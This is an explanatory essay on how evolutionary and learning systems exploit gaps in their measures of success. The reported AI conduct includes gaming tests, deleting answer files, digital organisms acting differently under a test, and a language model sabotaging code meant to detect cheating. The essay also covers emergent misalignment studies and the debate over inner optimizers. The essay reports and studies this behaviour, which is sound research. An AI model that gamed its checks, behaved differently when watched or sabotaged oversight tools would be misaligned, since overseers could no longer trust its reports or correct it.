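This process is consistent with ordinary selection. *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest* (Tejero, Marín and Montero, 2011) shows in a simplified model that crossing the error threshold is much like selecting a more robust species. Robustness to copying errors was already part of fitness, but a designer who measures only speed leaves it out of her fitness measure. At a low mutation rate, she can do so without noticing.

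### When a better score leads away from the goal

The score itself can mislead the designer, however strongly she selects on it. Suppose she evolves a robot to find the exit of a maze and scores it by how near the exit it finishes. One corridor ends a metre from the exit, behind a wall. The real route first leads away, to a point eight metres from the exit. A robot that stops in the dead end outscores one that has discovered the first half of the real route, so selection keeps the robot in the dead end and discards the other. Researchers call such a problem deceptive, because steps that improve the score lead away from the goal.

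Stronger selection makes this worse because it is even quicker to remove the robots that turned back. Weaker selection sometimes helps. On the artificial problem Cliff, where the score drops sharply partway to the target, the (1,λ) algorithm takes polynomial time with a suitable λ because it occasionally accepts a worse string. A version that keeps the parent whenever it is better needs exponential time. However, theorists have few other convincing examples, and the right λ is again hard to know in advance. If λ is well above the threshold, the offspring nearly always include a perfect copy of the parent, so discarding the parent makes no difference.

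In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) tried a more radical method, novelty search, which ignores how close a candidate is to the goal. The program describes each candidate's behaviour with a few numbers, such as the coordinates where a robot finishes in the maze, and compares it with the current population and an archive of earlier behaviours. The more a candidate differs from its nearest neighbours, the more offspring it gets. The program checks whether a candidate has reached the goal only to know when to stop.

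Novelty search gives a high score to the first robot that finishes in the dead end. Once several have finished there, the place is no longer new, and robots that finish elsewhere score higher. Novelty search significantly outperformed selection for the goal both in the maze and in a second task, teaching a simulated two-legged robot to walk. Even new ways of falling can be useful in the walking task, because a robot that falls differently may have learned to swing a leg, even if it covers less ground than one that lunges forward.

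### Trying to breed the same picture twice

Picbreeder is a website where people evolve pictures. A small neural network draws each picture, the program shows the user a set of mutants, and she picks the ones she likes to be the parents of the next set. Other users can continue evolving any picture she publishes. One line of descent produced a convincing skull in 74 generations, after passing through pictures that looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish.

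In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) chose six Picbreeder images and tried to evolve them again. They used the same networks and software, but replaced the users' choices with a score for resemblance to the chosen image. They raised the population from 15 to 150 and allowed up to 30,000 generations per run.

| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs out of 20 |
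| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 |
| Skull | 74 | 0 |

The one successful run for the eye took 4,840 generations. Even the networks that succeeded in reproducing the simple pattern were needlessly complex, with about 23 connections on average, while the original had 5. Woolley and Stanley explain that a score for resemblance rewards small local corrections, so the network grows by patching one part of the picture at a time. A Picbreeder user who likes symmetry can select it early, before the picture resembles anything, and later changes then build on it.

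Woolley and Stanley tested whether the score was just a bad measure of resemblance. They gave the program the correct network structure for the simple pattern and let it evolve only the connection strengths. It succeeded in 19 of 20 runs, so the score could guide a search when the remaining steps were small. They add that a more accurate score would have made the harder targets even more difficult to reach, because it would have penalized the doughnut more for not looking like a skull.

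More seriously, Woolley and Stanley chose the targets after the images had turned up. Picbreeder's users never had to produce a skull, and if they had found a convincing teapot instead, that might have become the target. The 74 generations also count only the line that led to the skull, not the branches that didn't lead to it. Woolley and Stanley acknowledge that users who start with a particular picture in mind often get frustrated, and that even a person would find it virtually impossible to evolve the skull again from scratch.

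The experiment is therefore good evidence that resemblance to a distant goal can be a poor guide to reaching it, but no evidence that a designer with a fixed goal would reach it by ignoring that goal. Woolley and Stanley suggest judging evolutionary algorithms by the variety of interesting things they produce, which suits a website for pictures better than a farmer who needs eggs.

### The limits of novelty

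A maze's outer walls limit where a robot can finish, so it soon runs out of new places. Without them, it can always find a new place by driving further away. *Evolutionary Algorithms using Combined Objective and Novelty*, a student project at Swarthmore College, removed the outer walls from mazes of this kind and found that novelty search could have trouble reaching the goal in reasonable time. Selecting for a blend of novelty and closeness to the goal was more efficient than selecting for either alone. This is a small piece of evidence, but it is consistent with how fast the number of possible behaviours grows. If each number that describes a behaviour can take ten distinguishable values, two numbers give 100 kinds of behaviour and eight give 100 million.

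Novelty becomes hard to define when many numbers describe each candidate. *BR-NS* (2021), which proposes a different way of measuring novelty, notes that most researchers have used fewer than eight. As the number of dimensions grows, a candidate's nearest and furthest neighbours become almost equally distant from it. For points scattered at random in a square, the distances between pairs typically differ from their average by nearly half of that average. In a cube with 100 dimensions, they differ by only about 6%. Almost every candidate then looks equally new, so selection has little basis for favouring one over another.

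The designer therefore has to choose a few numbers that capture what matters. Kistemaker and Whiteson found in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search* that the method's success depends on this choice. In the maze, the robot's final position works well because it separates the dead end from the real route. If the program recorded only how far each robot had driven, it would treat a robot that circled near the start the same as one that drove equally far towards the exit. Novelty search doesn't require the designer to specify the goal in the score, but the designer still needs some idea of which differences could lead to it.

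### Keeping the best of many kinds

Quality-diversity methods combine novelty with a score. The best known, MAP-Elites, divides the possible behaviours into a grid of cells and stores the highest-scoring candidate found so far in each. The program picks a stored candidate at random, mutates it, and tests the result. If the new candidate's cell is empty, or it scores higher than the candidate stored there, the program stores the new one in that cell. Otherwise the program discards it.

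In the maze, the floor can serve as the grid. The robot in the dead end and the robot halfway along the real route occupy different cells, so they never compete, even if the first scores much better. The second robot therefore survives and has offspring, some of which get further. Gardner's blocks of maize limited competition in a similar way, but here the purpose is to stop a promising, unfinished design from losing to a higher-scoring one that can't lead to anything better.

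Like multi-objective selection, the grid lets a designer see the alternatives before she chooses. If she sorts walking robots by height and number of legs, she gets a good short robot with four legs and a good tall one with two.

This requires more tests. Suppose she can run 100,000 in total. A grid of 100 cells averages 1,000 tests per cell, which is enough to refine each design. If she sorts by five traits with ten values each, the grid has 100,000 cells, as many as there are tests, so most designs never face a competitor and their quality barely improves. Selection is then too weak, for much the same reason as in the multi-objective method with ten traits. On an easy problem, where every improvement in the score also brings the goal closer, most of the tests in even a small grid go to designs she will never use.

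## How does evolution exploit gaps in the measure of success?

Researchers call it reward hacking when a candidate scores well on the measure of success in a way that does not serve the goal behind it. This is harder to notice than a robot stuck in a dead end, because the designer can see from the stuck robot's mediocre score that the search has failed, whereas the reward-hacking candidate's score is excellent.

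Lehman and colleagues collected stories of evolution exploiting gaps in the measure of success from researchers who evolve programs, robots and digital organisms. They think this is probably the most common way digital evolution surprises its users, because designers tend to overestimate how well a number measures what they want.

### Why loopholes turn up so easily

An evolutionary algorithm copies candidates according to their scores, which are its only information about what its designer wants. If one candidate solves the problem and another exploits a bug to get the same score, the algorithm treats them alike. The outcome then depends largely on which appears first.

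Evolution often finds the loophole because loopholes tend to be simpler than the intended solution. A creature can cover distance just by being tall and falling over, and each small increase in height takes it a little further. Walking requires it to move several joints in a coordinated rhythm, and a creature with only half of the rhythm may get nowhere.

Even a rare loophole will turn up if the search is large enough. If one variant in 10,000 exploits it, a run that tests 100 variants has about a 1% chance of finding it, and a run that tests 50,000 has a 99% chance.

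Selection then spreads the first exploit found. Suppose a program runs tournament selection on a population of 1,000, comparing two candidates at a time. A single candidate with the top score will have, on average, about two copies in the next generation and four in the one after. Unless chance eliminates it early, its descendants will make up roughly two thirds of the population after ten generations and nearly all of it after twelve. Partial solutions that might have led to real walking disappear over the same period.

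### Creatures that fell instead of walking

In the early 1990s, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures built from connected blocks, with a small neural network driving the joints. Body and network evolved together. To get creatures that moved well on land, he scored each one by its average ground speed over a life of ten simulated seconds.

Sims hoped his creatures would evolve limbs or snake-like movement, but they became tall and rigid and fell over, and some turned somersaults to keep moving. His measure rewarded any horizontal movement within a ten-second period, including movement gained by falling. When a stiff ten-metre tower topples, its centre moves about five metres sideways, an average of half a metre per second over that period. A 20-metre tower averages twice that. Sims closed the loophole by letting each creature settle before he began to measure.

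Another researcher, Krcah, had to change his measure more than once. He wanted creatures that jumped, and first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but some produced a tower that never moved and scored well because it was tall. He then scored each creature by how far the block that had started lowest rose above the ground. The best creatures now scored almost ten times better, but they weren't jumping. They had a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole, and they kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air. Krcah recognized the problem only when he watched them, because the scores alone looked like a breakthrough.

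### Programs that deleted the answers

GenProg is an evolutionary algorithm that repairs faulty software. It makes many altered copies of a program and breeds from those that pass the most tests.

In one set of experiments, the score measured how closely a program's output matched the correct output stored in text files. After several generations, many programs that were plainly still broken suddenly got perfect scores. One program had deleted the text files when it ran, and with nothing left to compare, the test registered no difference and gave full marks.

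Programs scored well when the measure detected no difference, which happened if a file was missing as well as if the answer was correct. This loophole didn't need to spread by copying, because a single program made the measure useless for all the others. Once every program has a perfect score, selection can't favor any of them, so progress stops.

GenProg exploited other gaps of the same kind. When the tests for a sorting program checked only whether the numbers came out in order, it produced a program that always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. When researchers limited how much processor time a program could use, it produced programs that slept forever, which takes almost no processor time. Lehman and colleagues explain that people write such tests with human programmers in mind, so they leave out rules a human wouldn't need to be told, such as not deleting the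 answers.

### Organisms that behaved differently under test

Charles Ofria worked with digital organisms, pieces of code that copy themselves. An organism could run faster, and so copy itself faster, by performing certain computing tasks. Ofria wanted to study how organisms become robust to harmful mutations, without faster copying affecting the results, so he tried to block every mutation that sped up copying. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it copied faster than its parent.

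At first the copying rates stayed constant, as he had planned, but later began to rise. He discovered that the test environment always gave the organisms the same inputs. Some organisms had evolved not to copy themselves when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then copied quickly in their normal environment.

Ofria changed the test to use random inputs like those of the normal environment. This helped, but organisms then evolved to perform the tasks at random, only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half of the time had an even chance of passing. It faced the test only once, and if it passed, it and any offspring it copied without error benefited from faster copying from then on. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and removing any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors in the normal environment.

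His first filter removed organisms that copied fast during the test, so it missed any that copied fast only outside it. A mutant that happened to stall on the test's inputs stayed in the population without needing any awareness of the test, and the filter deleted similar mutants that did not stall.

### Hidden selection

Ofria didn't score organisms on telling the two environments apart, but his set-up favoured those that did. This is hidden selection, in which part of the set-up favours a trait that nobody scored. A designer can't find it by reading her fitness function, because it may come from a filter, a time limit, a simulator or the order of the test questions.

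Cheney and his colleagues encountered this problem when they evolved the bodies of soft robots. To save computing time, their simulator used larger time steps for bodies with fewer cells. Bodies with only a few cells evolved. During one large step, their lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected the collision and pushed them out with an upward force. The robots used this free energy to vibrate across the floor. Body size was not part of the score, but the simulator gave small bodies an advantage that no real robot would have.

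Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved neural networks that had to learn which objects were food and which were poison. They changed the answers at random in each generation so that networks couldn't inherit them. Some of the best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of what they sensed. Food and poison had always alternated, so a network could succeed by eating every second object. The researchers solved the problem by shuffling the order.

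Researchers can look for hidden selection by running the same set-up with parents picked at random instead of by score, much as breeders keep an unselected control line. If a trait still rises in run after run, the cause must be the set-up or the mutations. This test would expose a filter like Ofria's, but not the simulator's advantage for small bodies, because that advantage worked through the score.

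### Do repairs ever end?

Fixing one loophole may reveal another. William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using a well-tested model of the forces between atoms. The program placed all the atoms at the same point. After the physicists corrected the model, the program found an excellent result that broke a different law of physics, and they ended the collaboration. Gagné and his colleagues evolved a lens system that outperformed earlier solutions by a factor of two, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. Experts know many such limits but don't think to write them down.

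But repairs often succeed. After Sims dealt with falling over and fixed several errors in his simulated physics, his creatures evolved many realistic ways of moving. GenProg's users eventually got working programs too. A designer only has to close the loopholes that her search would find before the real solution, and the number of those depends on how the search produces its variants.

### When a language model writes the variations

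Random changes to code mostly break it. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, gets its variations from a language model, which can write working code. The user supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluation function, and the system then repeats a loop:

1. It selects some of the better-scoring programs from its database and puts them in a prompt along with the user's advice.
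2. The language model writes altered versions of them.
3. The evaluation function runs each new version and scores it.
4. The system stores the best of the new programs, and the next round draws on them.

AlphaEvolve can keep its stored programs varied by using a grid, like MAP-Elites does, or by dividing them into separate "islands", according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026).

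In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried the loop on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several. They usually evolved programs that search for a solution instead of programs that state one, and gave each search program a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve the best solution found so far.

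They also saw a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited flaws in the set-up. One source was evaluators that checked only some of the infinitely many points where a condition had to hold. Suppose a problem asks for a function that never falls below zero, and the evaluator checks 1,000 evenly spaced points. A function that touches zero at each of those points and dips below it in between will pass. If the dips improve its score, selection will favour them.

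A language model also changes which loopholes are easy to find. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues, 2026), a user study carried out at Google DeepMind, includes a mathematician whose run produced a new kind of list with a different meaning of "length". If a score depends on how many items a list contains, such a list can be counted as having a thousand items while holding five. Random changes to single characters would almost never produce the several lines of consistent code that this requires, but a language model can write them in one step. The same ability lets it make large improvements in one step, so a designer can't easily remove the risk without losing the benefit.

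AlphaEvolve can't modify the evaluation function, which rules out the simplest kind of tampering. The redefined list changed the function's input instead.

### What the critique agent caught and missed

Bäuerle and colleagues followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. They describe reward hacking as a frequent failure. One participant said that when a run seemed to be going well, often "it was cheating".

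The developers had tried to prevent this with a critique agent, a language model that checks an experiment before it starts. Its prompt lists patterns that had led to reward hacking during development. The agent was effective at spotting common problems in the set-up, which helps because a full experiment can take days and thousands of calls to a language model. But other hacks commonly emerged during the runs. A check based on known patterns can't be expected to recognize a new one, and some gaps appear only after a long search.

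Participants dealt with the rest by inspection. They looked at pictures of the solutions, checked whether scores were rising by more than rounding errors, and often stopped a short exploratory run to correct the evaluation before starting a longer run.

One exchange in the study shows why a perfect measure can be hard to use. A participant wanted to slice every edge of a figure with as few flat cuts as possible. A score that counted only complete solutions gave the search almost no guidance, so the participant asked about partial credit, but noted that solutions that slice 99% of the edges can be very different from those that slice all of them. A developer suggested a large penalty for each missed edge, so that the search could move around but complete solutions would still rank first. Partial credit makes progress easier, but it also rewards designs that the mathematician doesn't want,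 as the score for closeness to the exit did in the maze.

Bäuerle and colleagues don't give a rate of reward hacking with or without the critique agent, so it is unclear how much the agent helps. They acknowledge that evidence that their tools work is limited. They also work for the company that built the system, though if anything this makes their report of frequent failures more credible.

### Agents that rewrite themselves

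AlphaEvolve improves programs that other people will use. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applied evolution to the program that writes the changes. The system starts with one coding agent, made of ordinary code around a fixed language model. The agent can edit files, including its own code.

In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. An agent's chance of selection rises with its score and falls with the number of offspring it already has, but is never zero. The parent studies its own test records, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its code. The system tests this new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it works and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical design that changes itself only after proving that the change is beneficial,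 whereas Zhang and colleagues' system relies on tests instead of proofs.

After 80 rounds, the evolved agent solved 50% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a set of programming problems from existing software projects, up from 20%. Much of this improvement was real. With a newer underlying language model, the original agent solved 19% and the evolved one 59.5%. The agent evolved on SWE-bench also solved 28.9% of the tasks in Polyglot, a separate set in several programming languages, compared with the original's 14.2%. It should not have improved there if it had only learned to exploit SWE-bench.

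Selection can also inflate a score without any loophole. In a separate run on Polyglot, the researchers chose agents using a subset of 50 tasks. The best agent's score rose from 14% to 38% on that subset but from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full set, so nearly a third of the apparent gain disappeared. An agent that solves 30% of such tasks overall will often score six or seven points higher or lower on 50 of them by luck, and the highest of many scores tends to be a lucky one. Some of the agent's improvements may also have suited those 50 tasks better than the rest.

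Zhang and colleagues also made a preliminary attempt to use the system to reduce hallucination, in which a language model makes things up, but an agent improved its score without the intended improvement in behaviour. A single case can't establish how often this happens. It does fit their warning that if a benchmark leaves out something that matters, such as safety, repeated self-modification could make the mismatch worse with every generation.

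### The same failures without evolution

Reward hacking doesn't require a population or offspring. In reinforcement learning, a single agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward and becomes more likely to repeat what worked. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the collection by Lehman and colleagues, contains 26 stories from many kinds of machine learning that show the same patterns.

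Some systems did what the task literally specified without achieving its purpose. For example, an agent playing a video game sought out drug-induced hallucinations inside the game that made it appear successful. Others broke constraints that their developers had thought secure, and some of these got around human oversight in tasks with physical objects. Dharna and colleagues argue that large models trained on internet data have not solved these problems and can make them worse, because a more capable system has more ways to reach a high score.

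The same process also produces discoveries. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, a kind of move players had learned never to make there. Some thought the operator had made a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game, and players have since adopted the idea. In Go, winning is both the measure and the goal, so an unexpected way of winning is still a success. Mathematicians and robot builders seldom have such a complete measure, but if they penalize everything unfamiliar, they will lose some of the discoveries they hoped for.

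### From anecdotes to rates

Neither collection can show how common reward hacking is. Lehman and colleagues asked for surprising stories and selected 32 of the 90 submissions. Researchers whose experiments worked as intended had no reason to submit. Two of the organizers, Lehman and Clune, also worked on the later collection, so it isn't fully independent confirmation. The stories are still good evidence of how loopholes arise, because researchers found the cause in each case, and removing it often fixed the problem.

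Measuring the rate of reward hacking requires a fixed set of tasks and a rule for what counts as a hack. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used both in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* and found that reward hacking fell as evolution continued. Their system, AIDE², has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent tries to improve code for a given task on a fixed budget, guided by a score it can see. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code. The system grades each new version on data the research agent never sees and keeps the version with the highest grade so far.

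Over eight days, the system produced 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The researchers then had agents from this lineage speed up kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics chips. This kind of task had played no part in the selection. Each agent saw how fast its kernels ran in isolation. The researchers then put the kernels into programs that train neural networks and measured the speed there, testing 38 combinations of kernel and program. They counted a combination as reward hacking if the kernel ran more than 1.02 times as fast as the original in isolation, but crashed in training or lost more than half of that gain.

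| Agent | Reward hacking | Combinations out of 38 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting agent | 55% | 21 |
| Best agent at step 47 | 39% | 15 |
| Best agent at step 85 | 32% | 12 |
| Agent built by the company's engineers | 39% | 15 |

The fall from 21 to 12 is encouraging, but the numbers are small. If the combinations were independent, a simple test suggests that chance would produce a difference this large about one time in 15. The gap of three between the final agent and the human-built one could easily be luck. All the evolved agents came from a single run, and the company that ran it sells such agents.

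Under this counting rule, a kernel that is 50% faster in isolation and 20% faster in training is a hack, although it is a real improvement and the agent may not have exploited anything. An agent that never speeds up a kernel would have a hack rate of zero. The rates are therefore most useful for comparing agents under the same rule, and only alongside how much real speed each one achieves. They can't be compared directly with the stories of deleted files or falling creatures, because some of the hacks they include may not be exploits.

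Srikanth and colleagues say their results do not identify which rewrites caused the fall. The final agent's prompts include a reminder that the real score comes from hidden data and that robust solutions are better, which may have helped. Another new feature, a penalty for suspiciously high scores, can't have caused the fall by changing which final solutions the agent chose, because the penalty never changed that choice when the team replayed it on other held-out tasks.

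The private grade is a plausible cause. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current best agent on the visible score, so a system that selected on that score alone might have accepted them. Some of these differences were probably noise, but a hidden grade makes it harder for an agent to advance by fitting what it can see. Ofria's separate test failed because organisms could distinguish it from normal life, whereas AIDE²'s research agents had no access to the private results.

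The separation was not complete, however. One scoring script for the private data had a bug that made every test fail if any one did, and the final agent included a patch that prevented this. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system repaired the evaluation when it might have exploited it. But the patch shows that an agent's code could affect how the private evaluation ran, and an agent might have used the same access to make a harmful change.

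The searches were also short. The outer loop tried 99 rewrites, and each agent had only 20 steps to work on a kernel. An AlphaEvolve experiment can generate tens of thousands of programs. Srikanth and colleagues cite earlier research in which the gap between visible and hidden results widened on longer and more complex tasks. A loophole that one attempt in 10,000 would find probably never came up in their run.

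## Do evolved agents want what they were selected for?

The program that deleted GenProg's answer files survived because it scored well, but it didn't want a high score or anything else. An agent that learns or plans is different because it works towards an aim, which may not be what its designers scored.

Suppose a designer evolves robots in mazes that always have a lamp over the exit. A robot that heads for the exit and one that heads for the lamp get the same score, so selection favors neither. The designer needs to move the lamp away from the exit to find out which kind she has.

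### Why people use contraception

Humans are agents produced by natural selection. In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), Yudkowsky asks why people don't care about inclusive genetic fitness, the number of gene copies that individuals pass on through their own offspring and by helping relatives. Genes spread only by leaving more copies, yet people use contraception and eat sweets that do nothing for their chances of having children.

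An agent that cared only about reproducing could exist in principle. It wouldn't need hunger, because it would know that starving creatures leave no offspring. It would also stop eating sugar once sugar became harmful.

Yudkowsky uses the order in which abilities evolved to explain why humans don't care only about reproduction. Animals learned from rewards for millions of years before any could reason about distant consequences. No early brain could work out that eating fat now would help a child survive the winter, so genes that made fat taste good spread instead. When human ancestors began to plan, they planned how to get the things they already enjoyed. Replacing all those rewards with a single concern for reproduction would have required rebuilding much of the brain. It would also have required knowledge nobody had, since people have understood natural selection for less than two centuries.

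Selection on one criterion therefore produced many separate desires, each for something that used to go along with reproduction. These desires remained when people found ways to satisfy them without reproducing. Yudkowsky adds that a billion more years of selection might still produce creatures that care only about offspring.

His account fits what we know about people, but nobody can rerun human evolution to test it. Researchers can test parts of the account in simulated agents whose aims evolve.

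### Evolving the aims themselves

In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) simulated a world in which agents looked for plants to eat and avoided predators. Each agent had two small neural networks. The action network chose the agent's moves and changed as the agent learned. The evaluation network turned what the agent sensed into a single number for how good its situation was. Agents inherited the evaluation network from their parents, and it did not change during their lives.

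The agent became more likely to repeat a move in similar situations if the number rose afterwards, and less likely if it fell. Nobody told the agents that predators were dangerous, but an agent whose evaluation network rated predators highly would learn to approach them and would probably die before it had many offspring. Selection could therefore shape what the agents learned to seek without anyone scoring it.

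Ackley and Littman found that populations survived to the end of the simulation more often with both learning and evolution than with either alone, but they reported no statistical tests. In *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt the simulation and ran each version 4,000 times, stopping any run that reached 2,000 steps.

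| Agents | Average survival of the population (steps) |
| --- | --- |
| Learning and evolution | 1,075.5 |
| Learning only | 1,014.6 |
| Fixed random networks | 905.4 |
| Random movement | 863.8 |
| Evolution only | 836.9 |

Evolution combined with learning again did best, and its lead over learning alone is too large to be luck. But learning alone achieved nearly two thirds of the combination's improvement over fixed random networks, even though the learning-only agents had no inherited aims for selection to refine. Evolution without learning did worse than moving at random. Evolved aims therefore helped only modestly in this version of the world. Ackley and Littman did not report many of their settings, so the original agents may have gained more from evolved aims.

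### The bird that needed to be curious

Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, asked which aims would give a learning agent the highest fitness. They searched by computer through possible reward functions, the rules that determine how much reward an agent receives in each situation. For each function, they let agents learn from its rewards for a lifetime and then measured the agents' fitness.

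In one experiment, the agent was a bird in a grid of nine squares that formed three corridors, each open at the left and closed at the right. A worm lay at the closed end of one corridor, and the bird could see it only from the same square. When the bird ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors, chosen at random. Fitness was the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps.

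The obvious reward function gives the bird 1 for eating a worm and 0 for everything else. Singh and colleagues added a reward for doing something the bird hadn't done recently:

reward = a × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + b × (1 − 1/c)

Here c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. The novelty term is 0 if that was one step ago, 0.5 if it was two, and 0.9 if it was ten.

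| Reward | a | b | Worms eaten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fitness only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (random behaviour) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The bird rewarded only for eating worms ate about one in its whole life. It planned its moves with a model of the world that it learned from experience, but the model used only what the bird could currently sense, with no record of which corridors it had just checked. After finding a worm in one place, the bird expected to find another there and got stuck. The best reward function kept the bird moving by also rewarding novelty. An action it hadn't tried for ten steps earned 0.89, about six times the bonus for eating.

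A bird that understood the rules would not need this curiosity. It would check the other two corridors in turn and eat a worm about every nine steps, or more than 1,100 in a lifetime. The evolved aim only partly makes up for the bird's poor understanding. Singh and colleagues quote the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who reached a similar conclusion about people. An agent that fully understood the world would do best to want as many descendants as possible, but an agent without that understanding does better if it also values intermediate steps such as eating and sex.

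A short life has the same effect. In another experiment, agents had to learn to open boxes and eat the food inside before it escaped. In one version, the boxes were empty for the first half of the agent's life, so an agent rewarded only for eating had nothing to learn from until food appeared. The best reward function also made opening a box more rewarding than leaving it shut, so the agent practised on empty boxes and knew how to open them by the time they held food. A reward for eating alone would have been enough if the agent had a suitable learning method and unlimited time to learn in an unchanging world.

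Some other reward functions made agents open boxes even more often, but those agents didn't take the time to eat. So an aim that helps in moderation can reduce fitness when it is too strong, much like the fitness balance in a breeder's index.

The search was bound to find a reward function at least as good as fitness, because fitness was one of the options, so the informative result is the size of the difference. The experiment shows that selection for one thing can favour agents that pursue another, even when the original aim is available as a reward. It doesn't show how easily evolution would discover curiosity unaided, because Singh and colleagues chose the novelty term expecting it to help.

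Sorg, Singh and Lewis note in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* that when an agent has limited abilities, its designer can benefit from giving it goals that differ from her own. But those goals can become harmful if the agent's limits or surroundings change. For example, a love of novelty can help a bird search for a worm it can't see, but if the bird could see the worm from anywhere, the same love of novelty would send it down empty corridors.

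### Does the same apply to trained AI?

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) uses human evolution to illustrate a risk in machine learning. Training searches for a system that scores well, and that system may itself search for ways to achieve some aim. *Two notions of a goal* describes the concern that such an "inner" optimizer typically doesn't share the success metric of the "outer" process that produced it.

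The example is worth taking seriously even if evolution and training differ in detail. Both select systems by what they do in the situations they meet, so either can produce an agent that heads for the lamp instead of the exit. A capable system with such an aim may find ways to satisfy it that never came up in training, as people did with contraception.

Quintin Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), replies that evolution and training act on different things. Natural selection changes genes, which set up a brain's learning process and innate rewards. The brain then learns throughout life, and selection can't correct individual lessons. AI training repeatedly changes the network that does the acting as it learns. In this respect, evolution is like a dog breeder who can only choose which litters to keep, while training is like an owner who corrects the dog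 each time it steals food.

Pope also questions the contraception example. People who use contraception grew up in the modern world and learned their values there, not in the ancestral world. So comparing them with their ancestors is more like comparing two models trained on different data than like watching one trained model fail in a new situation.

These differences give designers far more control than evolution had. But frequent correction helps only with behaviour that the person correcting it sees and recognizes as wrong. A dog whose owner corrects it whenever she sees it steal food may learn only not to steal while she is in the room. People also learn from modern surroundings, but they inherit a taste for sugar that helps determine what they learn to want.

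In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023), Kaj Sotala objects to judging people against genetic fitness. Fitness is only a count, which we can calculate for any trait. At any given time, selection favoured a particular trait in a particular environment, such as a liking for sweet fruit where sugar was scarce. People seem to have missed the target only if we treat fitness as the target. Measured against the traits that selection favoured, they have turned out much as they were selected to be. They still like food and sex, and they love their children.

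This is a strong objection to saying that evolution tried to make people care about fitness and failed. It is less reassuring for designers, who do have a goal and can miss it. Sotala's point suggests that they ask which traits the training rewards, and in which situations, instead of assuming that the system will adopt either their goal or an arbitrary one.

Human evolution can show that selection for one thing can produce agents with other aims, but one case can't establish how often this will happen in trained AI systems. Experiments on those systems are better evidence of how often it will.

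### When cheating on tests spreads to other behaviour

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied what else a language model learns when it learns to cheat. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, told a model about ways to pass coding tests without solving the problems, either in its instructions or by training it further on made-up documents that described the tricks. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on coding tasks where the tricks worked, taken from Anthropic's own training programme. One trick was to end the program with a signal for success before the tests ran.

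The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. When asked to help write code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to bad behaviour in general.

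A small change to the training instructions, telling the model that cheating was acceptable, reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75–90%, although the model still cheated more than 99% of the time. This method is called inoculation prompting. A likely explanation is that the model had learned from human writing that people who cheat tend to be untrustworthy in other ways. Rewarding it for forbidden cheating would then strengthen those other traits too, whereas cheating with permission is not a sign of untrustworthiness.

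Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found the same pattern in Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available model. They used 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, which a correct solution would fail. Misbehaviour rose as the model learned to cheat, but with inoculation prompts it stayed close to the level of models that never learned to cheat.

They also tried giving the model the same message in advance, through about 56,000 documents that described cheating as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model's answers then favoured cheating, and it defended that view in debate. But after it learned to cheat, it behaved worse than models that had never seen the documents, with misbehaviour scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across four training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs without the documents. A model's stated values can therefore be a poor guide to how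 further training will affect it.

Other attempts found less misbehaviour. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom trained four open models at the UK AI Security Institute. All four learned to cheat when their instructions described the tricks, but the worst models misbehaved in only about 4–6% of cases on average. The rate varied greatly between tests. In one, a trading assistant could get its role expanded by falsely accusing a human colleague of breaking the law, and a model that had learned the tricks from documents did so 65% of the time. The researchers also tried inoculation prompts, but agreed with a commenter that the results were too noisy to conclude much from.

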